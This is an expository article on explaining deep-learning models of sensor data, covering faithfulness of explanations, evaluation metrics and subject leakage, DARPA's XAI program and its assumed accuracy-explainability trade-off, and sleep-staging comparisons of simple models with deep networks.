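# Explaining deep-learning models of sensor data without losing accuracy

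## Sensor data, deep learning and what counts as an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their results. One part of the field deals with sensor data, the signals that wristbands, scalp electrodes, phones and vibration probes record over time. Deep networks can use these signals to detect a seizure or a cracked bearing, often accurately, but they are black boxes, meaning that a person cannot follow how they get from the signal to the result.

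Many researchers expect that making a deep-learning model explainable will reduce its accuracy. In *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, a review of models that infer what people are doing from sensors, Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that linear classifiers and decision trees are not expressive enough for realistic recordings. In *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026) complain that readable features "too often" reduce performance. This expectation can be tested empirically, but doing so is harder than it looks because both "explanation" and "accuracy" can mean several things.

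### A recording as a table of numbers

A sensor takes readings at regular intervals, and a recording is the resulting list of numbers. Each stream of readings is a channel. The medical wristband that Kuschel and colleagues used in their experiments measures movement, heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweat) and skin temperature. Software cuts the recording into windows, which are slices of fixed length that the model classifies one at a time. Suppose a window lasts 30 seconds and the band supplies four channels, each with 32 readings a second. The window then holds 30 × 4 × 32 = 3,840 numbers, in a table with 960 rows, one per moment, and four columns.

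Other sensors produce bigger tables. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) uses two-second windows of electroencephalography (EEG), the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. Each window contains 500 readings from each of 19 electrodes, or 9,500 numbers. Vibration sensors on machines take readings much more often. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) uses bearing recordings with 42,000 readings a second, so ten seconds of a single channel contains 420,000.

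To train a model, researchers label each window, for example as "seizure" or "no seizure". A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

### Computed features and learned ones

In the older approach, a researcher decides beforehand which properties of a window matter and computes them. These properties are called features. The simplest kind is mean heart rate, the sum of the 960 heart-rate readings divided by 960, which gives a figure in beats per minute that a nurse could check. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, computed 14 features for each of 18 electrodes, including the strength of the signal in five frequency bands. This replaced 4,608 raw numbers with 252 features.

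A classifier that receives only features computed from sensor data cannot use information those features leave out. For example, a window in which heart rate climbs steadily from 70 to 90 has the same mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation as one in which it falls steadily from 90 to 70. Kuschel and colleagues gave one of their comparison models these four statistics. A classifier with only those statistics cannot tell the two windows apart.

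A deep network takes in the raw table and arrives at its own features during training. A *convolutional network* does this with filters, short rows of weights that slide along the signal. For one channel, a filter with weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ gives at time $t$ the output

$$h_t = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, x_{t+k}\Big),$$

where the $x$ values are the readings and $b$ is a constant. With the weights −1, 0 and +1, the output is large wherever the signal rises steeply. A pooling step keeps only the largest output in each short stretch, so that exact timing matters less, and the next layer applies new filters to what remains. The network that Brookshire and colleagues rebuilt has four such layers. Two small layers of 20 and 10 units then combine the results, and two final outputs stand for Alzheimer's disease and its absence.

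A *recurrent network* of the common LSTM (long short-term memory) type processes the table row by row and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each row, learned weights determine how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new reading to add. A *transformer* compares all the rows with one another. For every moment, it computes a weight for every other moment and mixes their contents in proportion to those weights, so it can directly combine a jerk of the wrist in second 2 with a jump in heart rate in second 25. Kuschel and colleagues used an LSTM to tell resting from stepping and a transformer to detect seizures.

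The middle layers of these networks also produce features, but these have no names or units. A filter in the third layer, for example, outputs a combination of combinations of readings, and nobody chose it. The four networks that Aggul compared range from 1,730 to 227,667 weights.

### Why signals are harder to explain than photographs

A popular way to explain a network's prediction is an importance map, which scores how much each part of the input mattered. This works fairly well for photographs, because people can recognize what the map highlights, such as a dog's ears. On an acceleration signal, the map might highlight the stretch between seconds 14 and 15, where the viewer sees only a wiggle with no obvious meaning.

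*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on TimeSeries Data*, a 2021 survey, attributes the difference to the viewer, who can usually understand the content of an image but may need expert knowledge to understand a signal. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) adds that highlighting shows which parts of the input were relevant, but not how the model used them. Heart traces are an exception among signals because cardiologists learn to read their shapes, so a highlight on an electrocardiogram can mark a feature that has a name. Most sensor signals have no such tradition of interpretation, and Kundu and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between the measurements and the human actions they are supposed to reveal.

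Expertise does not always help, though, because the property that matters may not have a specific location in the signal. A tremor that repeats five times a second is spread over the whole window, so a map over time marks either everything or a few arbitrary peaks. The viewer doesn't learn from either that the rhythm mattered. Kuschel and colleagues raise a related problem. When a map marks several stretches in several channels, the viewer cannot tell whether each mattered by itself or only together with the others.

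### What people want to know

The right kind of explanation depends on who needs it. A developer about to release a model wants to know what it has learned across thousands of windows. One worry is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but not in real use, such as the hum of the one amplifier that recorded all the patients. A neurologist or maintenance engineer looking at a single alarm wants to know why the model made that prediction. The person wearing the band wants to know when to believe it. Kundu and colleagues similarly distinguish developers, who can use detail about individual features to diagnose errors, from clinicians, caregivers and operators, who need descriptions they can compare with their own knowledge.

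An answer to one of these questions may not help with another. Knowing why the alarm went off at three in the morning does not show the wearer how often such alarms are right. That depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often it is correct.

A *local* explanation covers one prediction, while a *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over many inputs. Collecting local explanations does not automatically produce a global one, because there is no obvious way to average a thousand maps that each highlight a different second.

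Researchers also differ over where the explanation should come from. An *interpretable model* is designed so that a person can follow at least the final steps to the prediction. For example, anyone can read the whole of a decision tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions. A *post-hoc explanation* describes the behaviour of a finished model without changing it. Kundu and colleagues find that post-hoc methods dominate activity recognition because they work with networks that already perform well. In their view, interpretable designs give more faithful explanations but need careful construction and transfer less easily to new datasets.

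Post-hoc methods explain a model without changing it, so the model loses no accuracy. The risk is that the explanation, being separate from the model, can misdescribe what the model computed. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches that computation.

Suppose a wristband model classifies its wearer as exercising whenever average skin conductance exceeds 5 microsiemens. In one window of data, heart rate averages 118 and conductance averages 8, so the model outputs "exercising". An explanation tool attributes this output to the high heart rate. That explanation is wrong, though a doctor might well accept it. Replacing the heart-rate readings with a constant 70 leaves the output unchanged, while lowering the conductance to 2 changes it to "resting". Because heart rate and sweat usually rise together, the false explanation would look right on nearly every window. But if the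 band is loose and the conductance reading falls below 5, the model will classify a runner with a pulse of 150 as resting.

Kuschel and colleagues use this kind of tampering to test explanations. They replace the features that an explanation ranks highest with average values from the training data and count how often the predicted class changes. If the explanation is good, the class should change often, and it should hardly ever change when they replace the features ranked as unimportant. Such checks are necessary even when a model is accurate. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), networks with accuracy above 95% still produced many importance maps that missed the informative features.

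### Measuring performance

Learning performance is how well a model predicts on data that was not used to train it. The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of windows that the model labels correctly. Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If 10 windows in 100 contain a seizure, a model that labels every window "no seizure" is 90% accurate but detects no seizures.

*Macro F1* guards against this. For a single class,

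$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the windows of that class that the model found, $FP$ the windows it wrongly put there and $FN$ the ones it missed. Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class weighs as much as a common one. The lazy seizure model gets 0 for "seizure" and about 0.95 for "no seizure", which makes a macro F1 of 0.47. *Balanced accuracy* works in the same spirit: it averages the share of correct answers within each class, and here comes to 50%.

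Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of seizures detected against the share of normal windows that raise a false alarm. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen seizure window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one (a tie counts as half), so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. As Vieira and colleagues point out, AUROC does not depend on how common the fault or disease is. It also does not show how well the model performs at the particular threshold its users adopt.

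How well a model appears to perform can depend on the measure used. In Aggul's data, 100 people had Parkinson's disease and 49 did not, so calling everyone a patient would give an accuracy of about 67%. A model built on the 252 features reached 68.0% accuracy on people who were not in its training data, but its balanced accuracy was 56.2%.

### Testing on new people and new machines

All of these figures can be badly wrong if the test windows come from people whose other windows were in the training set. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four imaginary people and a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person supplies ten records. If the records are split at random, the training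 set already contains many records with a speed of 0.4 and the label "healthy", so the model can score 100% by recognising each person rather than the disease. If the test instead holds out one whole person at a time, the model misclassifies the slow healthy walker and the fast patient, and its accuracy falls to about 50%.

Real recordings show the same thing. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, found it in voice recordings, and others in brain waves and phone data:

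| Study | Task | Measure | Same people in training and test | New people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's disease, EEG | Accuracy | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Seizure windows, EEG | Accuracy | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Aggul | Attention-deficit disorder (ADHD), EEG | Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Aggul | Parkinson's disease, EEG | Balanced accuracy | 92.0% | 56.2% |
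| Datta and Miranda Soberanis | Parkinson's disease, voice | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| Saeb and colleagues | Six everyday activities, phone | Accuracy | about 98% | 91–93% |

The two arms of the voice comparison also weighted the classes differently, so the difference between them may not come entirely from the split. Still, it makes sense that the drop is largest where each person has only one label, because a model can then get the label right by recognising the person. In the seizure task, the same patient supplies both kinds of window, so recognising the patient is not enough. Overlapping windows add to the problem because neighbours that share half their readings can end up on opposite sides of the split. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends splitting by person, device or recording, whichever forms an independent group.

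In machine data, a physical part such as a bearing corresponds to the person in data from people. Vieira and colleagues read 18 bearing-fault papers from 2025 and found that eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as load, and one did not describe its split. None reported keeping the test bearings out of training. Medical research has been only somewhat more careful. Of the 63 EEG studies that Brookshire and colleagues examined, 17 clearly kept the test subjects out of training.

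Leakage of this kind also distorts comparisons between models, including estimates of how much accuracy is lost by choosing an explainable one. Vieira and colleagues simulated 48 bearings with three features that carried real information about faults and 48 that only identified individual bearings. The best possible accuracy from the real information was 90.3%. When tested on bearings from its own training set, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of all 51 features) exceeded that limit and looked like the better model. On new bearings, a three-level decision tree did better once the training set included four or more bearings. Testing only on the training bearings would therefore have made the simpler model wrongly appear less accurate. Leakage can also make simpler models look better than they are. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, models built on hand-computed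 features lost more than 24 percentage points when the training and test data came from different people, while a compact convolutional network kept 72.7% accuracy.

Even when the data are split properly, accuracy estimates can remain quite uncertain, because their precision depends on the number of people far more than on the number of windows. Aggul had 15,014 windows from 121 children, yet the 95% interval for the best network's balanced accuracy ran from 65.6% to 80.4%. With data like that, nobody can tell apart two models that differ by three points, and finding no difference does not show that the models are equally good.

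The split should match the intended use, so separating people between training and test data is not always right. Saeb and colleagues allow a personal model, which will serve only one patient, to train on that patient's earlier recordings and test on later ones. M. A. Little, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, objects that splitting by person does not fix the underlying confusion of identity with diagnosis. A model trained on a few dozen people may still learn their individual traits, even if doing so no longer raises its test score. Other shortcuts can remain useful to the model however the data are split by person or part. Vieira and colleagues warn that every faulty bearing in a dataset might have been recorded with electrical interference that the healthy ones lack. The interference would then predict the label on new bearings as well,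 so the test score would look excellent and the developer would need another way to find out what the model had learned.

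## DARPA's Explainable AI program and the assumed trade-off

A test score does not show what a model has learned. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, devoted a four-year program to that problem. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), gives the example of an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items for further investigation. Such software often raises false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which recommendations to pursue without knowing the reasons for them.

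DARPA wanted to make models more explainable "while maintaining a high level of learning performance". It added this condition because it assumed an "inherent tension" between the two. It placed deep learning among the most accurate and least explainable methods, and decision trees at the other extreme. It based this assumption largely on the history of AI. Early AI programs drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps. But they were expensive to build and coped badly with the complexity of the real world. The machine-learning systems that replaced them worked better but were more opaque. Accuracy and opacity rose together over those decades, but that doesn't prove one requires the other, since the newer systems also had far more data and computing power.

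### A chart without measurements

The day after DARPA issued the call, its program manager showed prospective bidders a chart that plotted prediction accuracy against explainability (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Of the roughly fifteen techniques on it, deep learning was among the most accurate but hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. The program aimed to find new techniques that were more explainable and still highly accurate.

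Gunning marked the chart "notional", meaning that it sketches an idea and plots no measurements. Its axes have no units. Gunning and Aha called it notional again in 2019, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Turek, a later manager of the program, did the same in a July 2021 talk, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*.

Replacing the sketch with real data would be hard. The vertical order of the techniques depends on the task and on how researchers split the data, as the bearing simulation by Vieira and colleagues showed. Explainability, on the horizontal axis, is even harder to measure. Gunning and Aha argue that researchers must judge explanations by how much they help people, which no program can calculate from the model alone. Explainability also varies within a single technique. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but hardly anyone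 can follow one with three thousand questions.

Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) tried to measure the trade-off, using five common algorithms, four datasets and the perceptions of end users. They found that it was much less gradual than the straight line usually assumed, and that it varied with the situation. They concluded that rankings based on theory do not carry over from one application to another. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and rejects the idea of a general trade-off.

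### Three strategies

DARPA proposed three ways to make models more explainable. *Deep explanation* keeps the deep network but changes its design or training so that it learns features people can name. Gunning and Aha describe a system that answers questions about images, developed by a team led by the research company Raytheon BBN Technologies. The team matched units inside the network with visual concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those units respond to a picture, the system can translate their activity into the sentence "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

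A developer can also choose an *interpretable model* from the start. One of DARPA's examples was the Bayesian rule list, which Letham and colleagues had used to predict strokes. This is an ordered list of if–then rules, each with its own probability. The first rule that fits the patient gives the prediction, so a doctor can read every step that led to it. DARPA expected this clarity to reduce performance, but considered such techniques worth pursuing "even if their performance is less than optimal".

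*Model induction* treats a trained model as a black box, testing it only through its inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's 2016 method makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by hiding parts of a photograph, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, and the parts of the photograph with the largest weights serve as the explanation.

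Model induction is a post-hoc method, so it does not affect the model's accuracy, but its explanations may not be faithful to the model. The other two strategies can reduce accuracy because they change the model that makes the predictions.

Eleven teams in DARPA's program began developing explainable AI systems in May 2017. Their first test problems mostly used photographs, video, text, computer games and simulated vehicles. None of the problems that Gunning and Aha list used recordings from wristbands, electrodes or vibration probes, so the program's results apply to sensor data only by analogy.

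### Measuring whether explanations help

The program placed unusual emphasis on experiments with people. DARPA made tests with real users a condition of funding and appointed the Naval Research Laboratory as an independent evaluator. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has pointed out that it is unclear how many developers of supposedly explainable systems ever run such tests.

The evaluators' framework has four main measures of an explanation's effect on its user:

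- *Satisfaction* is the user's own rating of how clear and useful the explanation is.
- The *mental model* is the user's understanding of the system. Researchers can test it by asking the user to predict what the system will do in a new situation.
- *Task performance* is how well the user does the job that the system is supposed to support.
- *Appropriate trust* is the ability to tell when to follow the system's recommendations and when to ignore them.

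A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose software flags 100 video clips for an analyst, and 20 of the flags are false alarms. The analyst finds the explanations clear and can predict which new clips the software will flag, so satisfaction is high and the mental model is good. But if the explanations persuade the analyst to accept all 100 flags, they have not improved the analyst's decisions, and the analyst's trust is not appropriate.

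Gunning and Aha set out four experimental conditions:

| Condition | What the user works with |
|---|---|
| Without explanation | The explainable system, with its explanations switched off |
| With explanation | The same system, explaining every recommendation, decision or action |
| Partial explanation | The same system, with some parts of its explanations removed |
| Control | A state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself |

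Switching the explanations on and off shows what they contribute, since the underlying model stays the same. Partial explanations show which parts of an explanation matter. The comparison most relevant to the assumed trade-off is between the control and the explainable system with its explanations switched off, because it can reveal whether making the model explainable has reduced its performance. The evaluators also planned to compare the explainable models' accuracy directly with that of the best non-explainable ones.

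This design could have supplied the measurements that the 2016 chart lacked, but Turek's overview at the end of the program does not compare accuracy across the eleven teams. Its only accuracy figures are for one image-recognition method, Guided Zoom. Comparing teams directly may also have become harder. In 2016 DARPA planned to test all the systems on common problems in a phase called "Comparative Evaluations". By 2019 Gunning and Aha were calling this phase "Government Evaluations" and wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the problems.

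DARPA also hoped to reduce the need for user studies. The call required a separate team of psychologists to deliver a computational model of explanation after 24 months, in the form of software that could predict how effective an explanation would be. The team was to check its predictions every year against the results of the other teams' systems. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition took on the work. In their 2019 schedule, Gunning and Aha call the model "theoretical" rather than computational. Their diagram shows an explanation changing the user's mental model, which in turn affects performance and trust. This is useful for deciding what to measure, but it doesn't produce a number that an experiment could confirm or refute. Turek lists no working predictor among the program's results. Developers therefore still have to test explanations on people to find out whether they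 work.

### What the user studies found

By 2021 about 12,700 people had taken part in the program's studies. About 10,800 of them worked through an experiment on their own, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

According to Turek, users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved users' work only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong and particularly valuable in unusual cases. They could also hinder users, because interpreting an explanation takes mental effort that could otherwise go to the task. Turek adds that the measures can change over time, so a single short session may be misleading.

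These findings are plausible, but Turek presents them as brief takeaways without effect sizes, so it is hard to know how large or consistent the benefits were. Some of the outcomes are also not obviously good. For example, he reports that people trusted a self-driving system significantly more when they could give it advice as well as receive explanations, but by the program's own standard, more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted.

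In another of Turek's examples, a team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a model that detects collapsed lungs in medical images. The system selected similar images to teach radiologists how the model reached its decision. The radiologists predicted the model's answer better than they predicted whether the patient had a collapsed lung, so they had evidently learned something about the model.

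Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University published their results in more detail. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* describes an experiment with 124 people and a simple strategy game, in which an AI agent controlled a tank and chose which of four areas to attack. One group saw no explanations. Another saw importance maps of the game screen, which showed what the agent was attending to. A third saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected from its options, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

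Each participant predicted 14 of the agent's decisions, seeing the actual choice and any explanation after each prediction. They then wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions. Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with none. The reward bars helped more than the maps in predicting the next decision, but every group's success varied widely from one decision to the next. No group showed evidence of improving with practice. The researchers concluded that no single type of explanation was best for all people and all situations.

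They next built an agent that plans by searching a tree of possible moves, and showed this tree to 11 people. Another 11 saw explanations from an agent without such a tree. The first group made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second made 20. This suggests that a model's design affects how much people can get from its explanations, but the sample was tiny and counting statements does not show whether they were correct.

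Changing what the users did produced the clearest improvement. The researchers adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. Participants predicted what the agent would do, then described what it did and why. A comparison group saw the same explanations without these questions. People who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 in the comparison group. They also found significantly more of the agent's ten known reasoning flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. A developer who tests an explanation without considering how people will work with it may therefore underestimate its value.

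### Can explaining raise accuracy?

In his 2021 talk, Turek claimed that explainable AI "can improve ML performance", which would reverse the assumed trade-off. His evidence was Guided Zoom, a method that uses importance maps to correct an image classifier's mistakes. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species, 120 dog breeds and 100 aircraft variants. Categories like these can differ in small details, and a network often ranks the right answer second or third. The network's first choice was correct for 86.9% of the dog photographs, but the correct breed was among its top five for 98.9%.

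To prepare the method, the researchers compute an importance map for each training photograph that an ordinary convolutional network classifies correctly. They cut out a small patch around the map's peak, such as the bird's head. They then black out that area and repeat the process, which might produce the tail and then a wing. Each patch gets its photograph's label, and a second network learns to identify the species from patches alone.

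When a new photograph arrives, the first network proposes its top three classes. For each candidate class $c$, the method cuts out the three patches that most support that class and passes them to the second network. It then computes

$$S_c = 0.4\,p_c + 0.3\,q_{c,1} + 0.2\,q_{c,2} + 0.1\,q_{c,3},$$

where $p_c$ is the first network's probability for the class and the $q$ values are the second network's probabilities for the same class, given each patch. The class with the highest total wins.

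Suppose the first network gives a bird a probability of 0.5 of being a yellow-throated vireo and 0.4 of being a yellow-breasted chat. The second network then scores how closely the patches chosen for each species resemble that species. The vireo patches get 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the chat patches get 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The totals are 0.35 for the vireo and 0.57 for the chat, so the method changes the answer to chat.

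Bargal and colleagues call the patches "additional free supervision". A normal label gives only the right answer for the whole photograph. The patches also indicate which parts of the photograph support that answer, and nobody has to mark them by hand. The wider claim that training a model to explain can raise its accuracy is based on similar reasoning: if training includes information about the reasons for an answer, the model is less able to reach the right answer through a shortcut.

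The method improved accuracy on all three image sets. The figures below are for three candidate classes. Turek's figures differ slightly from the published ones. ResNet-101 is the ordinary network, and MA-CNN is a stronger one that already examines several parts of an image.

| Image set | ResNet-101 alone | With Guided Zoom, Turek | With Guided Zoom, Bargal and colleagues | MA-CNN alone | MA-CNN with Guided Zoom |
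|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 88.4% | – | – |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 90.7% |

On the birds, the gain over ResNet-101 is about 160 more correct answers on some 6,000 test photographs. With MA-CNN, the gains shrink to 1.1 points on birds and 0.8 on aircraft. This makes sense if much of the benefit comes from examining parts of the image closely, which MA-CNN already does.

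It is also unclear how much the explanations contribute to the improvement. Guided Zoom adds a second network, and combining two networks often improves accuracy by itself. The second network also receives its patches at close to their original resolution, which could improve accuracy too. Bargal and colleagues do not compare their method with one that cuts patches at random, which would show whether the importance maps contribute anything.

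Even if the maps do account for the gain, the experiment supports the wider claim only indirectly. Guided Zoom works on the original network's output after training, so that network never learns to explain its predictions. The method would move a network upwards on DARPA's chart, but the researchers did not test whether people understood the predictions any better, which would move it to the right. With three candidate classes, the final answer depends on ten sets of probabilities from two networks, which may well be harder to follow than the original prediction.

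Guided Zoom would also be hard to apply to sensor signals such as a tremor, which offer no single place to zoom in on.

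## Sleep staging: simple models against deep networks

Sleep research offers a more direct test of the trade-off on DARPA's chart, because many groups have tried their models on the same few public datasets. In a sleep study, a person spends the night wearing electrodes that record brain activity (EEG), eye movements (EOG) and muscle tension at the chin (EMG). A specialist then assigns each 30-second window of the recording, called an epoch, to one of five stages: wakefulness, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, and three increasingly deep stages of non-REM sleep called N1, N2 and N3.

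An eight-hour night contains 960 epochs, which can take a trained person up to two hours to score. Vallat and Walker (2021), in *An open-source, high-performance tool for automated sleep staging*, describe YASA, a free program that scores them automatically. YASA uses hand-computed features, but most recent work on the task uses deep networks. Van Der Donckt, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022), in *Do Not Sleep on Traditional Machine Learning*, ask whether deep networks are needed.

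### From four signals to 1,048 features

Their system takes two EEG signals, one EOG and one EMG. It first filters out frequencies that carry little information about sleep, keeping 0.4 to 30 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) for the EEG and EOG and 0.5 to 10 Hz for the EMG. The filtering also removes mains hum, at 50 or 60 Hz. The researchers did nothing else to clean up the recordings.

The system then computes 131 features from each window. Some describe the shape of the signal over time, such as its standard deviation or how often it crosses zero. Others describe its frequencies. One example is relative power, the share of the signal's strength that lies in a given band:

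$$\text{relative power in a band} = \frac{\text{power in that band}}{\text{power from 0.4 to 30 Hz}}.$$

If the total power is 400 units and 240 of them lie between 1 and 4 Hz, the relative power of that band is 0.6. Deep sleep (N3) produces large, slow brain waves, so a high value suggests this stage.

A single epoch can be ambiguous, and human scorers look at what comes before and after it. The system therefore computes the same 131 features for eight windows, which gives 1,048 features in total. Four windows contain the epoch to be scored: the epoch alone, the epoch with the one before it, the epoch with the one after it, and all three together. The other four are the two preceding and two following epochs, each separately. The system can use later epochs without leakage because scoring takes place after the night is over.

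Van Der Donckt and colleagues fed these features to two kinds of model. The simpler one is logistic regression. It first replaces each feature value with a number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 that reflects its rank among the training values, so that a few extreme readings cannot dominate. It then computes a score for each stage $k$,

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{1048} w_{k,j}\,u_j,$$

and chooses the stage with the highest score. The other model consists of *boosted trees*. A training algorithm (here one called CatBoost) builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors that the earlier trees left, and the model adds up their outputs. Unlike logistic regression, it can learn that one feature matters only when another is high.

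### How the scores compare

The researchers kept each patient's nights together, so no one appeared in both the training and the test data. They used three sets of recordings from the Sleep-EDF collection and one from the Montreal Archive of Sleep Studies (MASS). The table gives macro F1. "Same dataset only" means the network was trained from scratch on that dataset, while "pretrained" means it was trained on other recordings first.

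| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Best network, same dataset only | Best network, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF SC-20 | 20 | 0.809 | 0.802 | 0.809 (XSleepNet2) | 0.817 (RobustSleepNet) |
| Sleep-EDF ST | 22 | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.786 (RobustSleepNet) | 0.810 (RobustSleepNet) |
| Sleep-EDF SC-78 | 78 | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.787 (XSleepNet2) | 0.788 (SleepTransformer) |
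| MASS SS3 | 62 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.847 (SimpleSleepNet) | 0.840 (RobustSleepNet) |

Van Der Donckt and colleagues highlight a score of 0.810 on SC-20, which is higher than either of their scores in the table. They got it by training boosted trees on the 58 people in SC-78 who are not in SC-20. They set aside RobustSleepNet's 0.817 because that network was trained on additional data, but their own boosted trees were also trained on more people than the 19 available in each round of ordinary testing. The fairer comparison on SC-20 is between logistic regression and XSleepNet2, which tie at 0.809.

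On ST, the simple models score slightly higher than the networks trained on the same data. They score 0.012 lower on SC-78 and 0.030 lower on MASS. The researchers suggest that deep networks need a lot of data, which would explain why the networks did worse on the two small datasets. But the networks' lead is larger on MASS, which has 62 nights, than on SC-78, which has 153, so the amount of data cannot fully explain the results.

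The simple models also had a small advantage because they used the chin EMG, and the networks in the table did not. Without it, the best simple model scores 0.803 on SC-20 and 0.809 on MASS, which widens the MASS gap to 0.038. Most of the earlier papers do not give results for individual patients, so nobody could test whether these differences are larger than chance would produce. With 20 or 22 people, a difference of 0.01 means very little. The results rule out a large loss of accuracy on these datasets, but the networks probably have a real advantage on MASS.

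### Can anyone understand 1,048 features?

It is less clear that these simple models are easy to understand. The logistic regression has 1,048 weights and one constant for each of the five sleep stages, or 5,245 numbers in all. Some of the networks have thousands of times as many, but 5,245 is still far more than anyone can keep in mind.

The numbers do have an advantage over a network's weights, because each belongs to a defined feature. For any epoch, a program could list the ten features that contributed most to the winning score. A sleep specialist would understand an entry such as "relative power from 1 to 4 Hz, previous epoch", but few clinicians could picture the two fractal dimensions or the seven versions of spectral entropy that are also among the features.

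Even a familiar feature can have a misleading weight, because many of the 1,048 features overlap. The share of slow waves in an epoch is usually close to the share in the 60-second window that contains it. If both values are 0.8, weights of 1 and 1 add 1.6 to the deep-sleep score, and so do weights of 3 and −1. The second pair could lead a reader to conclude that slow waves in the longer window count against deep sleep, even though both pairs produce nearly the same predictions.

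Boosted trees are even harder to interpret. Each tree is readable by itself, but a model typically contains hundreds, and its prediction is the sum of their outputs. In practice, people rely on post-hoc explanations for them, much as they do for deep networks.

Van Der Donckt and colleagues concede that their models are "not fully white-box" and call them "arguably more interpretable" than deep learning. They did not ask clinicians to use or explain the models. They left out feature selection because it improved performance only marginally, but a much shorter list of features might have made the model readable with little loss of performance. In one of their plots, which compresses all the features into two dimensions, the sleep stages separate well except for N1, which suggests that a shorter list could work. But each dimension combines all the features, so the plot does not show which few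 features a readable model should keep.

The experiment therefore shows that human-defined features can compete with features a network learned, but not that a model small enough to read can do so.

### Networks from 2025 and 2026

Networks have changed since 2022, particularly with the arrival of *foundation models*, which learn from a large collection of recordings before researchers adapt them to a particular task. Mehdi, Klén and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of State-of-the-Art Foundation Models for Sleep Analysis Under Channel Reduction*, compared several with YASA on recordings from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA). They used 270 people for training, 30 for tuning and 50 for testing. These are the scores from EEG alone:

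| Model | Preparation | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BIOT | Pretrained on EEG, then trained further on MESA | 0.724 |
| LaBraM | Pretrained on EEG, then trained further on MESA | 0.684 |
| SleepFM | Trained from scratch on MESA | 0.658 |
| SensorLM | Trained from scratch on MESA | 0.626 |
| MOMENT | Pretrained on many kinds of time series; only the last layer trained on MESA | 0.589 |
| YASA | Boosted trees on hand-computed features; no training on MESA | 0.472 |

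These results are weaker evidence against hand-computed features than they first appear, because YASA was the only model not trained on MESA and used one EEG channel while the others used three. About two thirds of its deficit against BIOT comes from N1 and N3. Its F1 for N3 (deep sleep) was only 0.18, even though deep sleep has distinctive slow waves, so the cause may be a mismatch between these recordings and those YASA was trained on. On N2 it did slightly better than MOMENT and SensorLM. The paper is also inconsistent about whether YASA was tested on the same 50 people.

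A larger model is not automatically more accurate. MOMENT, which has 341 million weights, did worse than SensorLM, which has 92 million and no pretraining. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of MOMENT's weights stayed fixed. Mehdi and colleagues used a single split of the data and warn that a different split could change individual scores by more than the differences between models.

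In *AnySleep*, Grieger, Raskob and colleagues (2026) present a network that accepts any combination of EEG and EOG channels. They trained it on about 18,000 nights from 13 datasets and tested it on other nights from those datasets and on datasets not used in training.

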